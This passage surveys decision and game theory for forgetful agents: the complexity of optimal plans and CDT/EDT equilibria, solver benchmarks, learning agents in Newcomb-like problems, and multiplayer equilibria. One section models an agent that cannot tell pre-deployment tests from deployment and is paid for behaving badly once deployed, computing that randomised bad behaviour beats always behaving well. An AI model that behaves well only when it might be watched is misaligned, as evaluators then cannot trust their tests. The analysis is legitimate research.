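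The agent in this problem is never absentminded, and the tree is only four moves deep. With absentmindedness, finding an optimal plan is NP-hard even for trees with one information set and a depth of three. Suppose an agent names a person, forgets doing so, and then names a person again, at the same information set. It gets 1 if the two people are friends and 0 otherwise. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the best plan is worth 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else. The agent achieves this by picking uniformly at random from that group, so it fails only when it names the same person twice. Finding k is NP-hard, so finding the value of the best plan is too.

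Accepting a roughly optimal plan does not make the problem much easier. In the clause problem, an agent that tosses a fair coin for each variable averages 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values makes a clause false. According to the 2026 study, for any fixed gap below 1/8, it is still NP-complete to distinguish problems where some plan reaches the target from problems where every plan misses it by at least that gap.

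Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, use the match with polynomials to show that deciding whether some plan reaches a given target is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The class contains NP, and every problem in it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

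It isn't clear whether the exact problem is in NP, partly because one can't always write down the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem with the expected payoff

x + x² − (16/3)x⁶.

The best x is about 0.58365, but no formula made of whole numbers, arithmetic and roots gives it exactly. Without absentmindedness, some pure plan is always optimal, so one can write an optimal plan exactly by listing its actions. The problem is also in NP if a very small error is acceptable.

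### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Every problem has a CDT equilibrium, since the ex ante optimal plan is one, but finding one is difficult. Because the exact probabilities may be irrational, Tewolde and colleagues look for a plan under which changing the action at a single visit gains no more than a small amount ε.

This problem is hard for the class CLS (continuous local search). Roughly, CLS contains problems solvable by moving uphill on a smooth function until no step helps, though this may take enormously many steps. It is the overlap of two older classes: PPAD, which captures the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria in many games, and PLS, which covers local search among discrete options. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in CLS, but they can't be NP-hard unless every "no" answer to a problem in NP also has a short proof, which most computer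 scientists doubt.

The problem is CLS-hard even without absentmindedness. It is also CLS-hard with a single information set, no chance moves and a depth of five. The proof that it is in CLS, and therefore CLS-complete, covers only problems with an easily computed minimum for the expected number of visits to any set the agent can reach. The causal review divides the slope of the payoff by the expected number of visits, so when visits are very rare, a tiny error in the slope can become a large error in the review. The driver always meets at least one intersection, so the proof covers his problem.

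These results assume that ε may be extremely small, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Gradient methods need a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, which is manageable for an error of one in a thousand.

EDT equilibria are as hard to find as CDT equilibria if there is no absentmindedness, because the two concepts then coincide. With absentmindedness, EDT equilibria seem harder to find. If a problem has only one information set, every EDT equilibrium is ex ante optimal, so finding one is as hard as finding the best plan. No algorithm can approximate an EDT equilibrium to any chosen accuracy ε in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the tree, unless two complexity classes that are widely believed to differ are equal. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues knew of no complexity class that captured the exact difficulty of finding an EDT equilibrium.

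Deciding whether some CDT equilibrium reaches a target ex ante payoff is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether some EDT equilibrium does. Since an optimal plan is always an equilibrium of both kinds, both questions have the same answer as the original question of whether some plan reaches the target.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT equilibria being relatively easy to find is a reason to use them, at least for some purposes. It seems a good reason to expect that agents with limited computing power will settle on a CDT equilibrium, but a weaker reason to call such a plan rational, since an agent that could find a better plan would want to use it.

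### Testing algorithms on large trees

The 2026 study by Tewolde and colleagues tests algorithms on 61 problems from three families, with trees of up to about 23 million nodes.

In the first family, someone tests an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't distinguish a test from deployment. The study's simplest example has at most two tests. The agent gets nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Once deployed, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. Suppose a first test takes place with probability 4/5, and if the agent passes, a second one does too with probability 4/5. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

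(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best plan is to behave well with probability g of about 0.55, which is worth about 2.43. Always behaving badly (g = 0) is worth 2, but it is also a CDT equilibrium, because the slope at g = 0 is −0.2. An algorithm that moves uphill from any g below about 0.02 will therefore end up at g = 0.

In the second family, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and for privacy has to forget everyone it found unsuitable. The task resembles Battleship played by someone who remembers hits but not misses. The third family consists of randomly generated trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

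The study compares three kinds of method. Gurobi, a commercial solver, is guaranteed to find a global optimum to within a small error if it finishes. Gradient descent, used here to maximize rather than minimize, moves the probabilities in the direction of the upward slope and then adjusts them so that they add up to 1. The study also tests an "optimistic" version and AMSGrad, which adapts its steps to past slopes.

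Regret matching, a method from the theory of learning in games, needs no step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much the action's slope exceeded the average slope of the current plan. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+, which also needs no step size, resets negative totals to zero after each round.

In the driver's problem, with the original payoffs and a starting plan of p = 1/2, the methods give the following plans.

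| Round | RM+ | Gradient, step size 0.1 | Gradient, step size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.585 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.610 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.000 |

RM+ makes two large jumps and then settles near 2/3. Gradient descent approaches 2/3 slowly with a small step, but with a large step it alternates forever between always continuing and always exiting.

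The researchers ran each method other than Gurobi from 12 random starting plans per problem and reported medians. Most runs had a four-hour limit. The researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad, and reported the best.

| Method | Problems where it converged | Problems where it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
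| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi finished only on small trees. On a simulation problem with about 34,000 nodes, it took an hour and 42 minutes to find a plan that regret matching found in 2.5 seconds. On larger simulation problems, all the other methods reached the same value, so the differences in plan quality come almost entirely from the other two problem families.

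Regret matching found the best plans on the large privacy problems, though sometimes slowly. On one with about 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a plan worth 15.87, while regret matching took well over two hours to find one worth 16.36. On most of the random trees with more than a million nodes, AMSGrad found slightly better plans than RM+, so the study's claim that RM+ almost never does worse seems too strong for random trees.

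Whether these methods find the best plan also depends on the problem. In the study's main table, they found it in every case where Gurobi finished. But the full results include a random tree of about 12,000 nodes where Gurobi found an optimum of 1.00 after nearly two hours, while gradient descent stopped at 0.97 and regret matching at 0.93. On another random tree, Gurobi had found a plan worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, compared with 0.65 for AMSGrad and regret matching and 0.55 for gradient descent.

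The researchers also construct problems where one kind of method succeeds and another fails. If the expected payoff is 16p²(1 − p)², the best plan is p = 1/2, which is worth 1. From almost any other starting point, regret matching jumps to 0 or 1 in the first round, as RM+ did with the driver. In the driver's problem, the slope at p = 1 moved RM+ back, but here the slope is zero at both ends, so regret matching stays there with a payoff of 0. Gradient descent finds the best plan if it starts close enough. With a different polynomial, gradient descent gets stuck on a low peak in the middle, while regret matching jumps to the best plan at one of the ends.

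### What a learning agent can settle on

These algorithms take the whole tree as input, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error sees only what happens after each choice. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such agents in problems where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action, for instance because someone predicts the policy.

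Their agents are value-based, meaning they estimate the future reward from each action in each state and tend to choose the action with the highest estimate. By the theorem, if such an agent's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. In those states, every action the limit policy sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy.

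The theorem assumes that the policy converges, that the probability of choosing an action whose estimate is at or very near the highest approaches 1, and that the estimates approach the true expected rewards under the limiting policy. The third assumption usually requires the agent to keep trying every action. If some action were better than the ones the agent was taking, the agent would eventually estimate it to be better and change its policy.

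In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with probability q, the agent's probability of taking one box, and the other box contains 5. Always taking one box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one, so an agent that meets the assumptions can converge only to taking both.

If the agent stops exploring, a weaker result applies, which requires only that the actions it still takes have equal expected rewards. Any deterministic policy, including taking one box, meets this condition.

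Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but an agent may never converge to one. In the problem of the traveller avoiding Death, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each option with equal probability. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't settle on this policy, so the action it favours keeps changing. Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which even agents that randomize more smoothly almost surely fail to converge.

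They leave imperfect memory to future work, but the same reasoning applies to the driver. Suppose he drives home every night and, for each action, averages the trip's final payoff over all the visits to an intersection where he took that action. If he continues with probability q, his averages approach the values that a causal thirder calculates, so he can settle only at q = 2/3.

The result changes if he updates his estimates in the way that many standard learning algorithms do. After continuing at the first intersection, he would not wait for the final payoff but would use his current estimate for the next intersection. Since he can't tell the intersections apart, this is an average over both of them. If both actions have the same estimate V, then continuing requires

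V = (V + q)/(1 + q),

so V = 1. Exiting ends the trip, so its estimate is still the causal thirder's 4q/(1 + q). Setting this equal to 1 gives q = 1/3. This plan is worth only 1 at the bar, a quarter less than the optimum. It isn't a CDT equilibrium either, because the driver's estimates are wrong. At q = 1/3, continuing is really worth 2.5 and exiting is worth 1. The theorem's assumption that the estimates become accurate therefore matters a great deal for an agent that forgets.

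## Games with several forgetful players

A single agent always has an optimal plan, even if it can't be found quickly, but a game with several forgetful players may have no stable outcome. The usual kind of stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. John Nash proved that every finite game has one in mixed strategies. Kuhn's theorem extends this result to behavioural strategies only when the players have perfect recall.

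Forgetful players are common. Halpern and Pass point out that most bridge players can't remember the complete bidding by the middle of a game. Software designers also make players forgetful on purpose. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the first superhuman AI systems for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified models of poker in which a player forgets unimportant parts of the past, leaving room for a more detailed picture of the present.

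### A driver and a policeman

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, add a policeman to the driver's problem. The driver has committed an offence and is trying to get away. She can't tell the two exits apart, and a camera will catch her if she takes the second. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he gets −1. If he or the camera catches her, both get 0.

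Suppose she continues with probability p at each exit. If the policeman is at the first exit, she escapes only by driving past both exits. If he is on the highway, she escapes only by taking the first exit.

| Driver's plan | Escapes if he is at the first exit (p²) | Escapes if he is on the highway (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit, p = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| p = 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
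| Always continue, p = 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, her expected payoff is

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any positive q this curve bends upwards in p, so her best reply is always p = 0 or p = 1. If q is 0, she should exit. In any equilibrium she would therefore have to use one of the two pure plans. But if she always exits, the policeman should wait at the first exit, and then she should continue. If she always continues, he should wait on the highway, and then she should exit. So the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

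The driver could solve the problem by tossing a fair coin before the trip to decide between always exiting and always continuing. If the policeman is equally likely to be in either place, she escapes half the time and neither of them can do better. No behavioural strategy can achieve this result. If she tosses the coin at each exit instead, then on a quarter of her trips she will continue once and then exit, which takes her to the camera.

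Nash's proof also fails here for behavioural strategies. It requires that if two strategies are best replies, every strategy between them is a best reply too. This holds for mixed strategies, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the strategies it mixes. But against a policeman who is equally likely to be in either place, always exiting and always continuing each give the driver a payoff of 1/2, while the behavioural strategy p = 1/2, which lies between them, gives her only 3/8.

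The same thing can happen without absentmindedness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a penalty shoot-out adapted from a 2008 counterexample by Philipp Wichardt. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If either player favoured one side, the other could exploit it, so both would have to be unpredictable in an equilibrium. But a shooter who makes each choice at random mismatches half the time and gets 0 on average. She could average 1 against a goalkeeper who dives at random by choosing the same side both times, so random play isn't an equilibrium either.

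Some games have no equilibrium in either mixed or behavioural strategies, and Halpern and Pass cite a 1957 example by Isbell. Nash's theorem covers players who choose only among mixed strategies, but an absentminded player may gain by randomising again at each visit to the same decision point, as the original driver does. To guarantee an equilibrium when all strategies are available, players must be able to draw a behavioural strategy at random before the game and then follow it.

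### Giving up control of later visits

Lambert and colleagues keep behavioural strategies and have each player consider changing only the present action, as in a CDT equilibrium.

The driver and the policeman then have an equilibrium. The policeman is indifferent between his two positions if p² = 1 − p, which gives p ≈ 0.618. On the road, the driver thinks she is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p). Exiting succeeds only there, and only if the policeman is on the highway, so it is worth

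(1 − q)/(1 + p).

If she continues at the first exit, she escapes with probability pq, and if she continues at the second, with probability q. Continuing is therefore worth

pq/(1 + p) + (p/(1 + p)) × q = 2pq/(1 + p).

The two actions are worth the same to her when q = 1/(1 + 2p), or about 0.447. Each is then worth about 0.34, so she has no reason to change what she does on a single visit.

Judged before the trip, the driver's equilibrium strategy is her worst reply to the policeman, because p = 0.618 is the minimum of her payoff curve. She escapes with probability 0.382, but if she always exited, the same policeman would miss her with probability 0.553. Her strategy passes the review because the slope is zero at a minimum too, as it was for Dai's driver at p = 1/4. On the road, exiting looks risky to her because she may already be at the second exit, a possibility that exists only because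 she planned to continue.

A cautious driver might still choose the plan, because it gives her 0.382 wherever the policeman waits, and no other behavioural strategy guarantees her as much. But that guarantee doesn't make the plan a good reply to what the policeman is doing, and a driver who knew his strategy and could plan at the start would abandon it.

### Why such an equilibrium always exists

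Lambert and colleagues prove existence by generalizing Gilboa's two-agent version of the driver's problem.

1. Replace each player by several agents who share the player's payoff. An information set that the player can visit at most k times gets k agents.
2. Before play, chance decides at random which of these agents acts at the first visit, which at the second, and so on. The agents don't learn the result.
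3. Each agent now acts at most once, so the new game has perfect recall.
4. If all the agents for one information set use the same probabilities, their behaviour corresponds to a plan in the original game. An agent gains by deviating exactly when the original player would gain by changing a single visit.
5. A version of Nash's fixed-point argument shows that the new game has an equilibrium with this symmetry.

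In the game with the policeman, two agents represent the driver, and each is equally likely to be the one at the first exit. The policeman needs only one agent because he acts once.

Step 4 depends on thirding. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium always exists under other rules for beliefs, and say that a proof that it does would take a different method.

### Four notions of equilibrium

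So far this test doesn't cover information sets that the players never reach, so it allows empty threats. Suppose the driver can surrender before she gets onto the highway, which gives both players 0. If she flees instead, the policeman can ram her car, which gives each of them −1, or let her drive on and play the game above. In one equilibrium, she surrenders because he plans to ram her. His threat is empty because, if she did flee, he would get −1 from ramming her but −0.382 on average from letting her drive on.

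Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring a sequential equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is also best at information sets that play doesn't reach. This game has none, because the part on the highway has no equilibrium of the ordinary kind. Lambert and colleagues therefore adapt four standard notions of equilibrium, listed here from weakest to strongest, to players who control only the present visit.

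- In a multiselves agent equilibrium, no player gains by changing one visit to any information set that play reaches. This is the CDT equilibrium for several players.
- A multiselves Nash equilibrium must also make sense as a whole plan for each player. Holding the other players' strategies fixed, the player must have a plan that leads to the same play and also passes the one-visit test at information sets that the player could reach by departing from it.
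- For a multiselves sequential equilibrium, all players may make small mistakes, so that every information set has some chance of occurring. There must be a series of such error-prone strategies, approaching the equilibrium, in which the possible gain from changing any one visit shrinks to zero.
- For a multiselves perfect equilibrium, the rules force every player to give each action at least a tiny probability. The strategies must be the limit of agent equilibria of these games as the forced probabilities shrink to zero.

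The fixed-point argument still works when the rules force small mistakes, provided all agents for the same information set face the same minimum probabilities. Each of these games therefore has an agent equilibrium, and some sequence of these equilibria converges to a multiselves perfect equilibrium as the mistakes shrink. Each stronger notion implies the weaker ones, so all four exist in every finite game.

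A perfect equilibrium is sequential because forced mistakes only slightly restrict what players can do. A player who can't gain within the restrictions can gain very little without them, and that gain shrinks to zero as the probability of mistakes does.

Lambert and colleagues use games with perfect recall, where the new notions agree with the standard ones, to show that no two of the four notions are equivalent. In Battigalli's example, the agent takes 1 because it would later choose 0 instead of 2. This is an agent equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. In another game, the first player can either take 1 for each player or let the second player choose between 2 each and nothing for either. If the second player threatens to choose nothing, taking 1 each is a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential one.

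In the last example, the sequential and perfect equilibria differ. Player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 chooses l or r without seeing this choice.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 chooses l | Player 2 chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| R | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If player 1 is certain to choose R, player 2 loses nothing by choosing r, and R and r form a sequential equilibrium. But if player 1 might choose L by mistake, l is strictly better for player 2, so the equilibrium isn't perfect.

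When players forget, the standard notions can lose the ordering in which every perfect equilibrium is sequential and every sequential equilibrium is Nash. The suboptimal sequential equilibrium that Kline found in a one-player problem isn't a Nash equilibrium, and another problem in the same paper has a perfect equilibrium that isn't sequential. The ordering still holds if players remember everything they observed and forget only what they did. Under the weaker condition of A-loss recall, sequential equilibria are still Nash equilibria, but perfect equilibria may not be sequential.

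Lambert and colleagues find their version of Nash equilibrium somewhat contrived because players must evaluate entire plans before the game, even though they can control only one visit. They also accept that their approach keeps a bad equilibrium in the password game and is less suitable when players have more control over their later actions.

### Choosing everything before the game

In Halpern and Pass's approach, each player chooses a strategy before the game and is committed to it. The choice must be good both at the start and at every information set, including those that play isn't expected to reach. Players may draw a behavioural strategy at random before the game, and they remember which one they drew.

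It is hard to specify which choices a player may change at an information set without letting it act differently at two points it can't tell apart. Halpern and Pass allow changes at the set itself and at any set that comes entirely after it, meaning that every point in the later set lies beyond some point in the earlier one. In the match nature game, the final choice between L and R doesn't come entirely after "chance went left", because the agent can also reach it when chance went right. An agent who sees left therefore can't change that choice and has no reason to depart from the optimal plan.

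However, a worse plan also passes this test. An agent who plans to continue after left, stop after right and end with L can't improve either of its first moves without also changing the final choice. Halpern and Pass therefore also allow changes at several information sets together. The final choice comes entirely after the two first moves when they are taken as a group, so the agent can revise all three, and only the optimal plan passes. Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium in their final sense, and every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

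The worse plan passes Lambert and colleagues' test. After left, continuing is worth 3 and stopping 2. After right, stopping is worth 2 and continuing would lead to −2. At the final choice, the agent believes chance went left, so L is worth 3 and R −6. These preferences are all strict, so very small mistakes don't change them, and the plan passes all four versions of the test.

The two approaches also give different results for the driver and the policeman. If the driver can toss a coin at the start and commit to the result, she can escape half the time. If she controls only the present visit, her chance of escape in equilibrium is 0.382. She can use the coin only if she remembers how it landed. She could recompute a probability like 0.618 at each exit if she forgot it, but she can't recompute the result of a toss. The coin is therefore a form of memory, which is why *Imperfect-Recall Games*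 leaves out mixed strategies.

Halpern and Pass show that remembering one's strategy can matter even when the agent doesn't randomize. If the payoffs of the match nature game are changed so that after right, L yields −6 and R yields 3, two plans are equally good, one for guessing left and one for guessing right. An agent who forgets which plan it adopted doesn't know what to choose at the end, so it might prudently stop after either chance move, which yields 2 instead of 2.5.

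Commitment before the game seems the better model for a person who makes a plan and can remember it, or for software whose designer chooses the whole program. The one-visit test fits a group of agents who never had an opportunity to agree on anything. We can't tell from the match nature tree which case we are in, because its first move is a chance move.

Even when players can commit to a plan, theories can disagree about what they should believe after their own mistakes. Suppose an agent can choose L and get 2, or choose R and reach another decision. There, r gives 1, while l takes the agent back to the first information set, where L now gives 0 and R gives 1.5. An agent who planned L can reach the second decision only by mistake. Halpern and Pass assume it will go back to choosing L, so it should choose r and get 1. They contrast this with a similar theory by Hillas and Kvasov, in which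 the agent infers that it is the kind of agent who chooses R, expects to do so again, and so chooses l to get 1.5. One mistake seems to be weak evidence that the agent will make another, unless both would have the same lasting cause.

Halpern and Pass also apply their approach to a driver whom chance may prompt to reconsider once, after which he remembers his new strategy. The earlier calculation for such a driver fixed his normal probability of continuing at 2/3, but here he chooses two probabilities at the bar, one for normal use and one for after a prompt. If prompts are very rare, he should continue with probability about 2/3 normally and about 1/3 after a prompt, so the two numbers that seemed to conflict are parts of a single plan. His normal probability should be slightly above 2/3 to make up for exiting more often after a prompt.

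### Which equilibria exist, and how hard they are to find

As in the one-player case, every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. But with several players, only a CDT equilibrium is guaranteed to exist.

| Equilibrium | Penalty shoot-out | Driver and policeman | Difficulty with several players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | None | None | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether one exists |
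| EDT | Exists | None | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether one exists |
| CDT | Exists | Exists | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

The shoot-out has an EDT equilibrium because nobody is absentminded, which makes EDT and CDT equilibria the same. The driver and the policeman each have only one information set, so changing what they do there changes their whole strategy, and an EDT equilibrium would have to be a Nash equilibrium.

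The results in the last column come from *Imperfect-Recall Games* and allow a small error ε. For Nash and EDT equilibria, the task is to distinguish games that have an exact equilibrium from games that don't even have an approximate one. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here x is a set of strategies and y is a possible deviation. Computer scientists believe such questions are harder in general than those in NP, where one only has to find a suitable x.

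The hardness proof for Nash equilibria places a game that has no equilibrium inside a larger game. One player can end the larger game at once or play on, and playing on may lead to the inner game. The larger game can therefore have an equilibrium only if that player ends it at once. Whether doing so is a best reply depends on how much the opponent could get in another part of the tree, and that part can contain a problem that is already hard to solve.

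CDT equilibria are much easier to find, and the problem of finding one stays in PPAD, the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. In Lambert and colleagues' construction, the number of possible orderings of the agents grows too fast for an efficient method, so *Imperfect-Recall Games* works directly with the original game. For each action, its procedure calculates the gain from switching to that action on one visit, raises the probability of actions with a positive gain, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The strategies that this procedure leaves unchanged are exactly the CDT equilibria.

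Accepting a moderate error makes the search efficient for a single agent, but with two players the problem remains PPAD-hard at that error even if both have perfect recall, so the added difficulty comes from having an opponent. The same paper also fills a gap in the one-player theory by showing that finding an EDT equilibrium is PLS-complete if the number of actions at each information set is bounded.

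### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the most one player can guarantee herself equals the least the other can hold her to, and an algorithm can find this value in polynomial time. When a player forgets, these two amounts can differ. The driver can guarantee an escape probability of only 0.382. The policeman can hold her to 1/2 by waiting in each place half the time, but he can't hold her any lower, because whatever odds he chooses, one of her pure plans escapes at least half the time.

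*Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when this gap is zero. It also shows that if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, the gap is at most 2ε. So whatever strategies the driver and the policeman use, at least one of them could gain at least about 0.059 by switching. In the penalty shoot-out the gap is 1, since the shooter can guarantee only 0 and the goalkeeper can't hold her below 1. Distinguishing games with no gap from games with a gap of at least ε is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even without absentmindedness.

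Removing chance moves doesn't make any of these problems easier, because an absentminded player can take the place of chance. Suppose chance picks one of two subgames with equal probability, and all payoffs in them are positive. To replace the chance move, let a player choose A or B twice at the same information set. A then B leads to one subgame, B then A leads to the other, and two matching choices pay nothing. If the player picks A with probability x, each subgame occurs with probability x(1 − x), so they are equally likely whatever x is. The player chooses x = 1/2 because it makes the zero payoff least likely. The general construction adds only one information set, and the number of times a player may have to visit it grows only logarithmically with the size of the tree.
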